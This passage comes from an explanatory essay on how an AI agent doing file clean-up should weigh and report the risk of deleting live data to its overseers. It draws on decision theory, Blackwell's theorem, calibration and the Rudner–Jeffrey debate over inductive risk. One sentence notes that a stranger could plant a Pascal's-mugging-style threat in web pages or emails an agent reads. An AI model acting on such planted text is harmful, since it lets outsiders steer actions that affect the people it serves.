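Better estimates wouldn't prevent this, as an experiment by Bengio and colleagues illustrates. Their agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a set limit caused an "explosion" that killed the agent and ended the game, which otherwise lasted up to 25 choices. The researchers ran 10,000 games per setting with several guardrails, including one that could use the true probability of an explosion. That guardrail kept deaths near zero when the cutoff was low, but the agent died often when the cutoff was 10%. If every choice had carried exactly a 10% risk, the agent would have had about a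 93% chance of dying within 25 choices.

A high total risk isn't always a sign of bad decisions. Suppose the 200 steps are deletions. With L = 5, each deletion is worth 0.97, compared with 0.8 for asking. All 200 deletions are worth 194, compared with 160 for asking every time, even though the agent will probably destroy some live data. With L = 1,000, each deletion is worth about −4 and all 200 are worth about −801. The cutoff derived from those stakes, 0.02%, would have flagged every deletion.

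If gains and losses add up across steps, an agent that weighs each step correctly has also weighed the total. The 1% cutoff fails because it treats the 0.5% risk at each step as zero, so the agent counts no risk over all 200 steps. Some losses don't simply add up. For example, if the first disaster would close the company, the company would also lose the gains from all later steps, so L has to include those gains.

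### Large risks divided into small ones

A cutoff can also miss a risk within a single step. Suppose the folder might hold live data from any one of ten projects, with a 0.8% chance for each and no chance of two at once. The total chance of live data is 8%. At L = 5, deleting is then worth 0.52, so the agent should ask. But a guardrail that checks each project separately against a 1% cutoff would not flag the folder, while one that checks the total chance of live data would.

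Outcomes can always be divided into more specific ones. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, ask whether "ten years of happy life" is one outcome or many, since those years could go in countless slightly different ways. If it is many, each may fall below the cutoff, and a rule that ignores such outcomes would then treat a good chance of ten happy years as worthless. In the extreme case, when a number is drawn at random from a continuous range, every exact value has a probability of zero, so the rule would ignore them all.

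### Budgets, groups and cautious estimates

One way to limit accumulated risk is to set a shared budget for the whole run. A designer can allow a total risk of 1% and subtract each step's risk from it. This works because the chance of at least one harm is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the harms are independent. Spread evenly over 200 steps, a 1% budget allows 0.005% per step. Two steps at 0.5% each would use it up. Scientists make a similar adjustment when they run many tests at once. Kaivanto and Steel cite particle physics, where a discovery requires a p-value below 0.0000003, compared with the usual 0.05 in many other fields.

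A risk budget limits risk only within its scope. If a company runs its agent 1,000 times and each run independently uses up a 1% budget, the chance of at least one disaster is 99.996%. A budget measured in probability also treats a 0.5% chance of losing a log file the same as a 0.5% chance of losing the customer database. Measuring the budget in expected loss avoids this second problem.

Grouping harms before comparing them with the cutoff fixes the subdivision problem. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a version called tail discounting, which uses the probability of an outcome "this bad or worse". Ten equally bad harms at 0.8% each now count as 8%, however finely anyone lists them. But the rule still ignores the worst outcomes, except to break ties, if their combined probability is below the cutoff. If the only danger is a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000, tail discounting values deletion at 1,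 although its expected value is about −7. Value-at-risk, a loss cutoff common in finance, has the same problem. Grouping harms within each step also doesn't address risk that accumulates across steps, which requires applying the rule to the whole run.

Bengio and colleagues instead change the estimate that is compared with the cutoff. Their cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm among all sufficiently plausible theories. Suppose an agent gives 90% probability to a theory on which an action is harmless and 10% to a theory on which it has an 8% chance of doing harm. The average chance of harm is 0.8%, which is below a 1% cutoff, but the guardrail uses the 8% estimate and rejects the action. A setting α determines which theories are plausible enough. Going from the most probable theory to the least, the guardrail includes each one whose probability is at least a share α of the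 combined probability of that theory and all those before it. The second theory here counts if α is 0.1 or less.

In the experiment, an α near zero made the guardrail reject almost every action, while an α near one led to frequent deaths. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories. The method protects against averaging away a dangerous possibility, but the designer has to choose both α and C.

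### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether any risk is de minimis, meaning small enough to ignore. The alternative to ignoring small risks is to count every outcome, however improbable, as an expected value calculation does.

The best-known argument against counting every small probability is Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith, 2022), a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions if you refuse. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a billion. One billionth of several billion deaths is several deaths, which is surely worse than losing a wallet, so you maximize expected value by handing it over. If you lower your estimate of the probability, he can threaten a worse disaster. An agent that reads web pages and emails could face the same trick,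 since anyone can put a threat in the text it reads.

Smith also points out that many people would refuse to kill someone to spare any number of others a mild headache, yet would drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache despite the minute chance of a fatal accident. If every headache counts equally, expected-value reasoning can support the refusal only if a death is infinitely bad. But an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so the same reasoning would also rule out the drive.

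*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) discusses the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every flip. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises it would give up everything they own to play and very probably end up poor. Monton concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

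Smith first sets out a simple rule of this kind. Choose a small threshold t. For each action A, drop every outcome whose probability is below t, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculate

DEU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A and N) · u(O), summed over the outcomes O,

where u(O) is the value of outcome O and N states that none of the dropped outcomes will happen. With t at one in a million, the stranger's threat disappears from the calculation and you keep your wallet. Smith treats this as permission to ignore small risks, and leaves open whether someone who counts them is also being reasonable.

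### Objections and replies

The rule runs into both problems described above, subdivision and accumulation. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that accumulation creates a dilemma. Suppose a chemical gives each of five million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 5,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide separately whether to allow it. Each town faces a 0.1% chance of a single death and may call that negligible, but about five people will die across the country. The decision should therefore account for everyone exposed, now or later, and the other risks they will face. But no regulator can foresee all that, so the rule can't serve as a shortcut for people with limited time and information, which is one of its main purposes.

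One reply is to apply the threshold to a policy instead of a single act. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash as about one in 100. The risk on one drive may be negligible, but a habit of wearing a seatbelt addresses the lifetime risk. This is the same idea as the shared budget, and someone still has to decide how much to include in the total. That may be easier for a company, which can count its agents' runs, than for a regulator trying to predict future chemicals.

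Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a further objection that applies even to a single choice. In their example, two playground paints are identical except that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk is below the threshold, a rule that ignores it entirely will rate the paints as equally good, though one is clearly better. Similarly, a flag with a threshold above 0.5% gives an overseer no reason to prefer a riskless command to an equally useful one with a 0.5% chance of destroying data. Tail discounting addresses this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties. But if the safe command takes one second longer, the commands are no longer tied, and the rule picks the risky one.

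A threshold can also make a decision depend on when information arrives. Suppose an agent with a 1% cutoff sees a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000, and is about to read a file that is equally likely to change this chance to zero or 1.6%. It refuses a backup that costs 1, because it counts the risk as zero. If the risk then rises to 1.6%, it will pay 10 for the same backup. On average it spends 5 on protection it could have had for 1. Kosonen (2022), in an Oxford thesis, examines stricter arguments of this kind, called money pumps, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. She considers one of them a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

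Expected value also has problems, and Beckstead and Thomas show that they are hard to avoid. In their example, the devil offers a dying man with one year left ten years of life with a probability of 0.999, then 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living beyond that night. Any theory must have one of three implications. A reckless theory implies that the whole series of trades is worth making. A timid theory implies that at some point even a vast gain can't make up for a slight drop in probability. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

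The same choice arises for losses, where Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend. For example, an agent that treats probabilities below 1% as zero would accept a 0.99% chance of losing a company's entire database to avoid a 1.01% chance of losing one file.

More refined thresholds haven't settled the matter. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either still gives reckless verdicts or produces circular preferences. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal given the evidence, rather than those that are merely improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, raise three objections, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Wilkinson, in *In defence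 of fanaticism*, instead accepts that a tiny chance of a large enough gain can be better than any certain gain, because he finds the consequences of denying this worse.

Another way to resist the mugger is to limit how bad any outcome can be rated. If a wallet is worth 1 and no outcome can be rated below −1,000,000, then a one-in-a-billion threat counts for at most 0.001. But near the limit, further deaths hardly matter, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Kosonen surveys these options and judges the debate inconclusive.

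This dispute gives little support to the cutoffs in the earlier examples. Its central cases involve probabilities like one in a billion and unlimited stakes. Lundgren and Stefánsson mention proposals to ignore risks below one in 10,000. They consider that threshold obviously too high, and it is only a hundredth of a 1% cutoff. The folder's value is also limited. An agent that calculates 1 − p(1 + L) with a realistic L can act sensibly without a threshold, as long as it doesn't rely on strangers for the value of L.

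### Why probable claims don't combine

If a program doesn't raise a flag, the next program may treat "there is no danger" as a fact. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, shows what can go wrong when a program collects many such facts. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. If a probability of 99% is enough to accept a claim, you may accept for each ticket that it will lose, since the probability is 99.9%. Together, the 1,000 accepted claims imply that no ticket will win, which you know is false.

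Now suppose an inventory shows that exactly one of 1,000 folders is live, but not which one. The agent labels each folder "stale copy" with 99.9% confidence, so every label passes a 99% cutoff. A clean-up program that trusts the labels will delete all 1,000 folders, including the live one. Raising the cutoff to 99.95% would prevent this, but the problem would return with one live folder among 10,000. Smith's simple rule also fails if it treats each possible location of the live folder as a separate outcome. With t at 1%, it would drop all 1,000 outcomes, leaving nothing to rescale.

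The paradox arises only if one folder is certain to be live, but combining labels is risky even without that certainty. If 100 folders each have an independent 98% chance of being stale, the chance that all 100 are stale is only 13%.

One response is to accept each claim separately but refuse to combine them. A person can follow that rule, but a program that receives only a list of labels has no way to know that it should. Passing on the probabilities is better, since 1,000 chances of 0.1% add up to one expected loss. But the chance that none of the folders is live, and that deleting them all does no damage, is 37% if the folders are independent and zero if the inventory is right. The clean-up program can't distinguish these cases unless the agent also reports how the risks are connected.

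## When one recommended action is enough

Reporting probabilities and the links between them takes more work than reporting a label. Sometimes a label or a single recommended action works just as well, and decision theory specifies exactly when, starting from two definitions.

A sufficient message lets its receiver decide as well as if they had all the sender's information. A garbling is a message that someone computes from another message with no new information about the state. The computation can drop detail, as when a program turns "2%" into "no flag", or add random errors, as a bad phone line does. Let p(m | s) be the probability of message m in state s, and g(m′ | m) the probability that the computation turns m into m′. Then

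p(m′ | s) = Σ g(m′ | m) · p(m | s), summed over all messages m.

The state s doesn't appear in g, so the computation adds no information about it.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that garbling corresponds exactly to a loss of usefulness. In the version given by *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), m′ is a garbling of m if and only if every decision maker who maximises expected utility does at least as well with m as with m′. This holds whatever their payoffs and whatever probabilities they started with. (Expected utility is expected value, with each payoff measured by how much it matters to the decision maker.)

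One half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose Ana receives only m′ and follows the best rule she can find, which picks an action a(m′) for each m′. Ben receives m. He can generate his own m′ with the probabilities g(m′ | m) and then do what Ana would do. In every state, his actions have the same probabilities as hers, so both expect

Σ p(s) · p(m | s) · g(m′ | m) · u(s, a(m′)), summed over all s, m and m′.

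Ben can also stop imitating her and choose the best action for each m, which gives him at least as much expected utility. So no expected-utility maximiser does better with the garbled message.

An agent's recommendation is a garbling of its posterior, meaning the probabilities it holds after seeing the evidence, because the agent computes the recommendation from those probabilities and the payoffs alone. A bare "delete" can therefore never be more useful to an ideal overseer than the 2% behind it. The posterior is in turn a garbling of the evidence (the file names and dates), but Simeone shows that this step costs nothing to a decider who cares only about the average result. The evidence affects the value of an action only through the posterior, so two sets of evidence that give the same posterior call for the same action. (A decider who wants a payoff that holds with a chosen probability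 can work from a well-chosen prediction set instead.)

### The case for a single action

The recommendation is never more useful than the posterior, but it is just as useful for a fixed decision. Suppose the overseer also puts L at 5 and has the same two options as the agent. Whether the agent recommends "delete" or "ask", she would have chosen the same action had she seen the posterior.

Economists rely on a more general form of this argument. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides in advance how to investigate a question and must report the result honestly. A receiver then updates her beliefs and acts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved that the sender loses nothing by reporting only a recommended action that the receiver will follow. Suppose we replace each possible report with the action it would lead her to take. When she hears "delete", her belief is an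 average of the beliefs she would have had after the reports that led to deletion. Deleting was best under each of those beliefs, so it is also best under their average, because an expected payoff is an average over states.

The result protects the sender's interests, as the paper's main example shows. A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and wants to reach the right verdict, while a prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor's best investigation recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent. (At even odds she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she convicts.) Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. With full information, they would always be right. A recommendation serves the receiver as well as full information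 only if the sender chooses it by the receiver's payoffs, so the folder examples below assume an agent that honestly tries to do so.

*The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) identifies a condition that the averaging step also needs. When the receiver's choice depends only on her beliefs, recommendations are enough if and only if any mixture of two beliefs that favour an action also favours that action. Expected-utility maximisers always meet this condition, but an overseer who investigates unless she is at least 98% sure that there is live data, or at least 98% sure that there isn't, does not. The agent might recommend closing the case both when the chance of live data is 1% and when it is 99%. Hearing only "close", she might put the chance at 50% and investigate.

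*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) explains how the revelation principle extends the idea to groups. Everyone confidentially reports what they know to a trustworthy mediator, who recommends an action to each person. If people could reach an outcome through another institution, with each following their own best strategy, they can also reach it by reporting honestly to the mediator and taking the advice. The mediator works out what each person would have reported under the other institution and what they would then have done, and recommends that action.

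The mediator makes recommendations only after hearing each person's private stakes and evidence, so this supports bare recommendations less strongly than it may seem to. An agent that never asked the overseer about her stakes and evidence lacks that information. Its "delete" is enough if the overseer has the stakes and options the agent assumed and no information the agent lacks, and if no later decision depends on the same beliefs.

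### Different stakes

Suppose the agent assumes L = 5, but the overseer would lose 1,000, like the owner whose backups had failed. From the recommendation "delete," she can infer only that the chance of live data is at most 3.3%, but her own cutoff for deleting is 0.02%.

To calculate her loss, suppose the agent's estimates are accurate and equal 0.01% for a third of the folders, 2% for another third and 10% for the rest. An agent that assumes L = 5 recommends deletion at 0.01% and 2%, while one that assumes L = 1,000 recommends it only at 0.01%. The table gives the average payoff per folder for overseers who make the best use of each message.

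| Message | Overseer with L = 5 | Overseer with L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Recommendation that assumes L = 5 | 0.893 | 0.800 |
| Recommendation that assumes L = 1,000 | 0.866 | 0.833 |
| The estimate itself | 0.893 | 0.833 |

The overseer with L = 1,000 gains nothing from a recommendation that assumes L = 5, and should ask every time. Obeying it would give her an average payoff of −5.77. By contrast, an overseer with L = 5 can safely follow an agent that assumes L = 1,000, although she will ask about the 2% folders when she should delete them. Each recommendation is better than the other for one overseer, so neither is a garbling of the other. The estimate is at least as good as either recommendation for both overseers.

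When a sender doesn't know the receiver's payoffs, Murra-Anton and colleagues replace the recommended action with a plan that gives an action for each case. For the folder at 2%, the plan would be "delete if your loss from deleting live data would be at most 9, otherwise ask". The overseer can calculate the 2% from this break-even loss, so a plan that covers every possible L contains the same information as the probability.

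### Different options

Now suppose both put L at 5, but the overseer can also move the folder to cheap storage. Moving it is worth 0.95 if the folder is stale and 0 if it is live, since someone then has to restore it. Moving is better than deleting when the chance that the folder is live is above 0.99%. At 2%, moving is worth 0.93 and deleting 0.88. At 0.01%, moving is worth 0.95 and deleting almost 1. The agent recommends deletion in both cases because it has no information about the storage option.

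Guarantees for a fixed task have a similar limit. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), damaged robots either choose a route or fall back on a safe default. The method uses 100 robots to set a safety margin that limits how often, on average, a new robot chooses an infeasible route. With a target of 5%, the highest rate in any split of the data was 5.8%. The guarantee assumes that new robots resemble those 100 and face the same mix of missions.

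### An overseer with a clue

Suppose the overseer has seen an email that is 20 times as likely if the folder is live as if it is stale. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply the odds of live data by 20. If the agent's estimate was 2%, it rises to 29%, and she should ask. If it was 0.01%, it rises to 0.2%, and with L = 5 she should delete. The agent recommends deletion in both cases, so she has to guess which estimate to update.

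The overseer also needs to know what the estimate is based on. If the agent has already read the same email, its 2% includes that evidence, and multiplying by 20 would count it twice.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the receiver has no other source of information. An encrypted report on the folder is worthless without the key, so the theorem ranks even the vaguest hint at least as high, but someone with the key would much prefer the report. *Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) shows when one message is more valuable than another whatever else the receiver knows. Each possible version of the better message must either reveal the state or determine what the other message would have been. The agent's estimate meets this condition when compared with its recommendation, because anyone who knows the estimate and the assumed payoffs can work out the recommendation.

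### A later decision

Suppose the overseer follows the advice and deletes the folder. A week later, she can pay 0.02 to keep a snapshot that could restore it. If the snapshot would prevent a loss of 5 should the data turn out to be live, it is worth keeping when the chance of live data is above 0.4%. She should keep it if the estimate was 2% and discard it if the estimate was 0.01%, but she has only the recommendation to delete, not the estimate behind it.

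A fresh recommendation would solve this. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, study a mediator who advises people at every stage of a process. Recommendations alone are enough when only one person acts, though they can be insufficient under a common definition of rational play when several people act. But the agent may have finished its run and discarded its probabilities by the time the snapshot decision comes up.

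Timing can also change how messages rank. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, adapt an example in which someone can see two tests, one right 75% of the time and the other two-thirds of the time. She will choose an option only if both tests favour it, and she pays to wait for the second test only if the first is favourable. She prefers to see the weaker test first because it is favourable in 60% of cases, compared with 65% for the stronger test, so she pays less often. They prove that one message is more valuable than another, whatever the later decisions and other sources of information, if and only if it meets the condition of Brooks and colleagues at every stage. An agent that passes on its current estimate at each step meets that condition relative to one that passes on only its recommendations.

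### One forecast for many users

A developer whose agent works for many overseers can't know every L in advance. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that providers often have to choose a predictor without knowing their users' payoffs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists can avoid this problem by passing on probabilities. An agent can do the same, but a trained model's probabilities only approximate the right ones.

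One requirement is calibration, which means that events given a 2% probability happen about 2% of the time. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), anyone who acts on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability will, on average, suffer the loss the forecast led them to expect, whatever their payoffs. But a calibrated forecast isn't necessarily informative. Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores the evidence and always gives the base rate is also calibrated.

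Decision calibration requires less. It groups cases by the action the forecast leads to, and requires the forecasts in each group to be right only on average. Suppose every folder has a 2% chance of being live, but the agent forecasts 1% for half of them and 3% for the other half. An overseer with L = 5 deletes them all. The average forecast is 2%, which is correct, so the forecast is decision-calibrated for her and its errors do her no harm. An overseer with L = 7 has a cutoff of 2.5%, so she asks about the folders with a forecast of 3%. Asking is worth 0.80, but deleting them would be worth 0.84 because their true chance of being live is 2%.

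*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that if a forecast is decision-calibrated for a decision, acting on it directly gives the best worst-case result of any policy based on the forecast alone. One forecaster can be decision-calibrated for many decisions, but the developer needs to know which ones. A guarantee for every bounded way of responding to a forecast requires full calibration, according to *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (2026).

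Omniprediction compares the forecast with rival decision rules instead. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of each action in each state. Let k_ℓ(p) be the action that would be best under ℓ if the forecast p were true. A predictor p is an omnipredictor with tolerance ε if, for every ℓ in a chosen family,

E[ℓ(k_ℓ(p(x)), y)] ≤ min over c of E[ℓ(c(x), y)] + ε,

where x is the evidence, y is the true state and c ranges over the rival rules. The developer trains the predictor once, and each user supplies only their own losses. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) calls such a predictor a "supervised sufficient statistic".

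The guarantee only compares an omnipredictor with the rival rules, so if none of them can recognise a live folder, the omnipredictor may not recognise one either. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that any forecast between an omnipredictor's and the true probability is also an omnipredictor. Very different forecasts can therefore satisfy the same guarantee.

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives a method for training an omnipredictor with about 1/ε² examples, the best possible rate. The resulting predictor always gives the same forecast for the same evidence, whereas earlier general methods with that rate chose forecasts partly at random, so two identical folders could get different numbers. *Panprediction* (2025) extends the omniprediction guarantee to many tasks as well as many loss functions.

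Training needs many more examples when there are more than two possible outcomes. An earlier method needed about (1/ε)^(4k+2) examples for k outcomes, while *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites newer work that needs about (1/ε)^(k+1). With three outcomes and ε = 0.1, the number falls from 100 trillion to 10,000, ignoring constants.

When forecasts must come one at a time, with no assumptions about what happens next, no forecaster can guarantee good results for every bounded proper loss. A loss is proper if the true probability is always the best forecast, and bounded proper losses include those of users who switch actions at any cutoff you like. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) shows that for every forecaster, there is a sequence of events and a proper loss between 0 and 1 for which the forecaster does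 worse than one of two simple rivals by at least 1/12 per forecast on average. The proof works by choosing the cutoff after the outcomes, to exploit the forecaster's mistakes. With a finite list of bounded losses, other methods bring the average shortfall down towards zero, so it helps a developer a great deal to know the possible stakes beforehand.

These guarantees are also less useful to users with high stakes, because they usually apply to payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes calibration decision loss as the most that any user with payoffs in that range can lose by trusting a forecast. With L = 1,000, the folder's payoffs run from −1,000 to 1, so an error of 0.001 on the scaled range can mean a loss of about 1 per folder, five times the loss from a needless question. If a scaled error of ε takes 1/ε²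 examples, keeping the error within 0.01 per folder would take roughly 360,000 examples for L = 5 and 10 billion for L = 1,000. These are crude worst-case figures, and folders with clear signs of live data might need far fewer.

### The cost of a longer message

Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for the effort of reading. Extra information can't hurt an ideal decider because she can ignore it, but an owner who approves hundreds of actions a day may start skimming and miss the number that matters. Attention is a bigger problem than bandwidth, since a probability adds only a few characters to a command. For the overseer with L = 1,000 in the table, seeing the estimate is worth 0.033 per folder more than seeing nothing, so she is better off without it if the effort of reading it outweighs that gain.

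One remedy is for the agent to send its estimate along with its recommendation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses Blackwell's theorem to show that an explanation computed only from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision maker who has both. Such an explanation can only help by making the information easier for real people to use. Similarly, an ideal overseer could work out the recommendation from the estimate, but a busy one saves time by reading the recommendation first, and can check the estimate when her stakes or evidence differ from the agent's. The agent can also log its estimates for later decisions, so nobody has to read them until they matter.

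The overseer can also tell the agent once that L is 1,000. Its one-word recommendations then earn her 0.833 per folder, as much as the estimates would. An agent that serves several overseers with known stakes needs at most one more kind of message than there are different cutoffs. For L = 5 and L = 1,000, three messages are enough: both overseers should delete, only the one with L = 5 should, or neither should. This works as long as the stakes stay the same and the overseers have no clues of their own. If the backups fail during the run, the agent's recommendations will still be based on the old L, and the overseer will need the estimates.

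## Who should weigh the stakes

An agent that is told L is 1,000 has to weigh the stakes itself, whereas one that is asked for its estimates leaves the weighing to the overseer. Philosophers of science have argued about the same choice since the 1950s, with a scientist in place of the agent and a doctor, official or manufacturer in place of the overseer. The scientist can announce a verdict, such as "this vaccine is safe", or report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough.

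### Rudner's argument for verdicts

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing the stakes. ("Qua" means "as". His claim is about the job itself, and not about the private opinions of the people who do it.) The argument has three premises:

1. Scientists, in doing science, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that it is probable enough.
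3. How probable is probable enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgements as part of their work. To support the third premise, Rudner compared testing a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. We would demand much more certainty about the drug. He also wondered how certain the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question that way.

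Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one on incomplete evidence. The argument's third premise is the idea behind the cutoff formula, in which a larger L lowers the acceptable chance of live data. Rudner worried that scientists often weigh the stakes by habit rather than consciously, for instance by adopting a customary significance level, and thought objectivity required them to state their value judgements openly. The same criticism applies to a designer who sets a flag at 1% because it is a round number.

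### Jeffrey's vaccine

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disputed the first premise. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the harm an error would cause, scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all, because that harm depends on what other people will do with the answer.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. To use illustrative figures, suppose tests give a 99% probability that it contains none. A doctor might need 99.99% before inoculating a child, while a vet might need only 95% for a pet monkey. Either verdict from the scientist will be wrong for one of them, since the doctor should reject the batch and the vet should accept it. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A scientific law is an even harder case, because people will use it in many decisions with very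 different stakes.

Jeffrey pointed out that adopting the strictest stakes to protect everyone would give the wrong verdict for everyone with less at stake. The monkeys, for example, would go without a vaccine that was good enough for them. He also doubted that anyone could determine what the strictest stakes are. With the folders, the overseer with L = 5 missed some worthwhile deletions when the recommendations assumed L = 1,000.

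Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each of them. He favoured the first option as a general account of science, but the second may suit an agent better than it suits a scientist, because an agent can easily redo its calculation for each user. He also conceded that in quality control the intended action is often clear from the context. The same is often true when an agent judges a single folder, so his objection is weaker there than for a model whose answers go to thousands of strangers.

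### Whether a probability is a verdict too

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. An agent can report an estimate without accepting it as correct. Suppose it has two methods of estimating the chance that a single folder contains live data, one giving 1% and the other 3%, and considers them equally credible. Its overall estimate is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3%, or 2%. The agent can report this without accepting either method, and it can average over uncertainty about the methods' weights in the same way.

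But the agent must also decide when to stop investigating, and that depends on the stakes. Suppose a check would reveal whether the folder is live but lower the payoff by 0.15. Checking first is then worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.8 − 0.15, or 0.846. With L = 5, this is less than the 0.88 from deleting straight away, so the agent should skip the check and leave its estimate at 2%. With L = 1,000, it is more than the 0.80 from asking, so the agent should run the check, after which its estimate will be 0% or 100%. Someone therefore has to weigh the stakes before the agent reports a probability, but that is no reason for the agent to distort its final estimate.

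Jeffrey admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious problems for such a theory. Even with that theory, the proposal would be hard to apply. It also looks nothing like ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their degrees of confirmation. He allowed that these serious difficulties might be fatal to his proposal, but denied that they could save the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

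### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi rejected both positions. His *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, argues that scientists can accept hypotheses without letting their own values influence the choice. Someone can accept a hypothesis with no practical aim in mind, and whether to act on it is a separate question. The rules of scientific inference could set the probability required for acceptance. A scientist committed to those rules would then need no further value judgements, though Levi left open whether the rules would set the same minimum probability for every investigator.

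Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, applies this to the drug. A scientist may accept that it isn't toxic and still oppose its general use until it has been tested further. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency.

Particle physics gives the distinction some support. Physicists require very strong evidence before claiming a discovery, partly because they search in so many places that chance alone will produce some apparent signals, and partly because a false discovery would misdirect later research. Neither reason requires them to compare harms to the public.

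Keeping the standard for belief separate from the standard for action is harder when a program receives the agent's output. If a clean-up program deletes every folder that the agent labels "stale copy", the confidence the agent requires to apply the label is also enough to delete the folder.

### Translating beliefs into a public scale

Even advisers who want to report only probabilities must translate their beliefs into a public scale that others can use. Steele's 2012 paper, *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion by arguing that this scale is often cruder than the beliefs themselves and that the translation involves value judgements. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "likely" for any probability from 66% to 100%.

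Rounding alone can create the problem. Suppose an agent must report whole percentages and estimates a 0.4% chance of live data. If it reports 0%, an overseer with L = 1,000 who takes the figure literally will delete the folder, which is worth about −3.0, instead of asking, which is worth 0.8. If it reports 1%, an overseer with L = 30 will ask, although deleting would be worth 0.876. The first overseer loses 3.8 when the agent rounds down, and the second loses 0.076 when it rounds up, so the better rule depends on whose losses count and how many overseers of each kind there are.

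A finer scale fixes this example, but Steele has a second argument, which completes Rudner's reply to Jeffrey by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A person can hold a belief without ever deciding to accept it, but publishing a figure is an act, and the adviser can foresee some of its effects on other people.

Beliefs can also be too vague for a precise scale. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) compares two urns that each hold 100 black and white balls. Someone has drawn two balls from the first and a million from the second, putting each ball back, and half the draws from each urn were black. The best estimate of the chance that the next ball is black is 50% for both urns, but the evidence for that estimate is much stronger for the second.

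Hill proposes reporting narrower ranges with low confidence and wider ones with high confidence. The higher the stakes, the more confidence the decision maker should require before relying on a range. An agent might report a 2% chance of live data with low confidence, 1–4% with medium confidence and 0.1–10% with high confidence. If an overseer with L = 8 accepts low confidence, she values deletion at 0.82 and deletes. If she requires medium confidence and judges by the worst figure in the range, she values deletion at 0.64 and asks. The agent gives the same report in both cases, and the overseer's attitude to risk determines which part of it she uses. This preserves Jeffrey's division of labour without requiring the agent to be certain of an exact probability.

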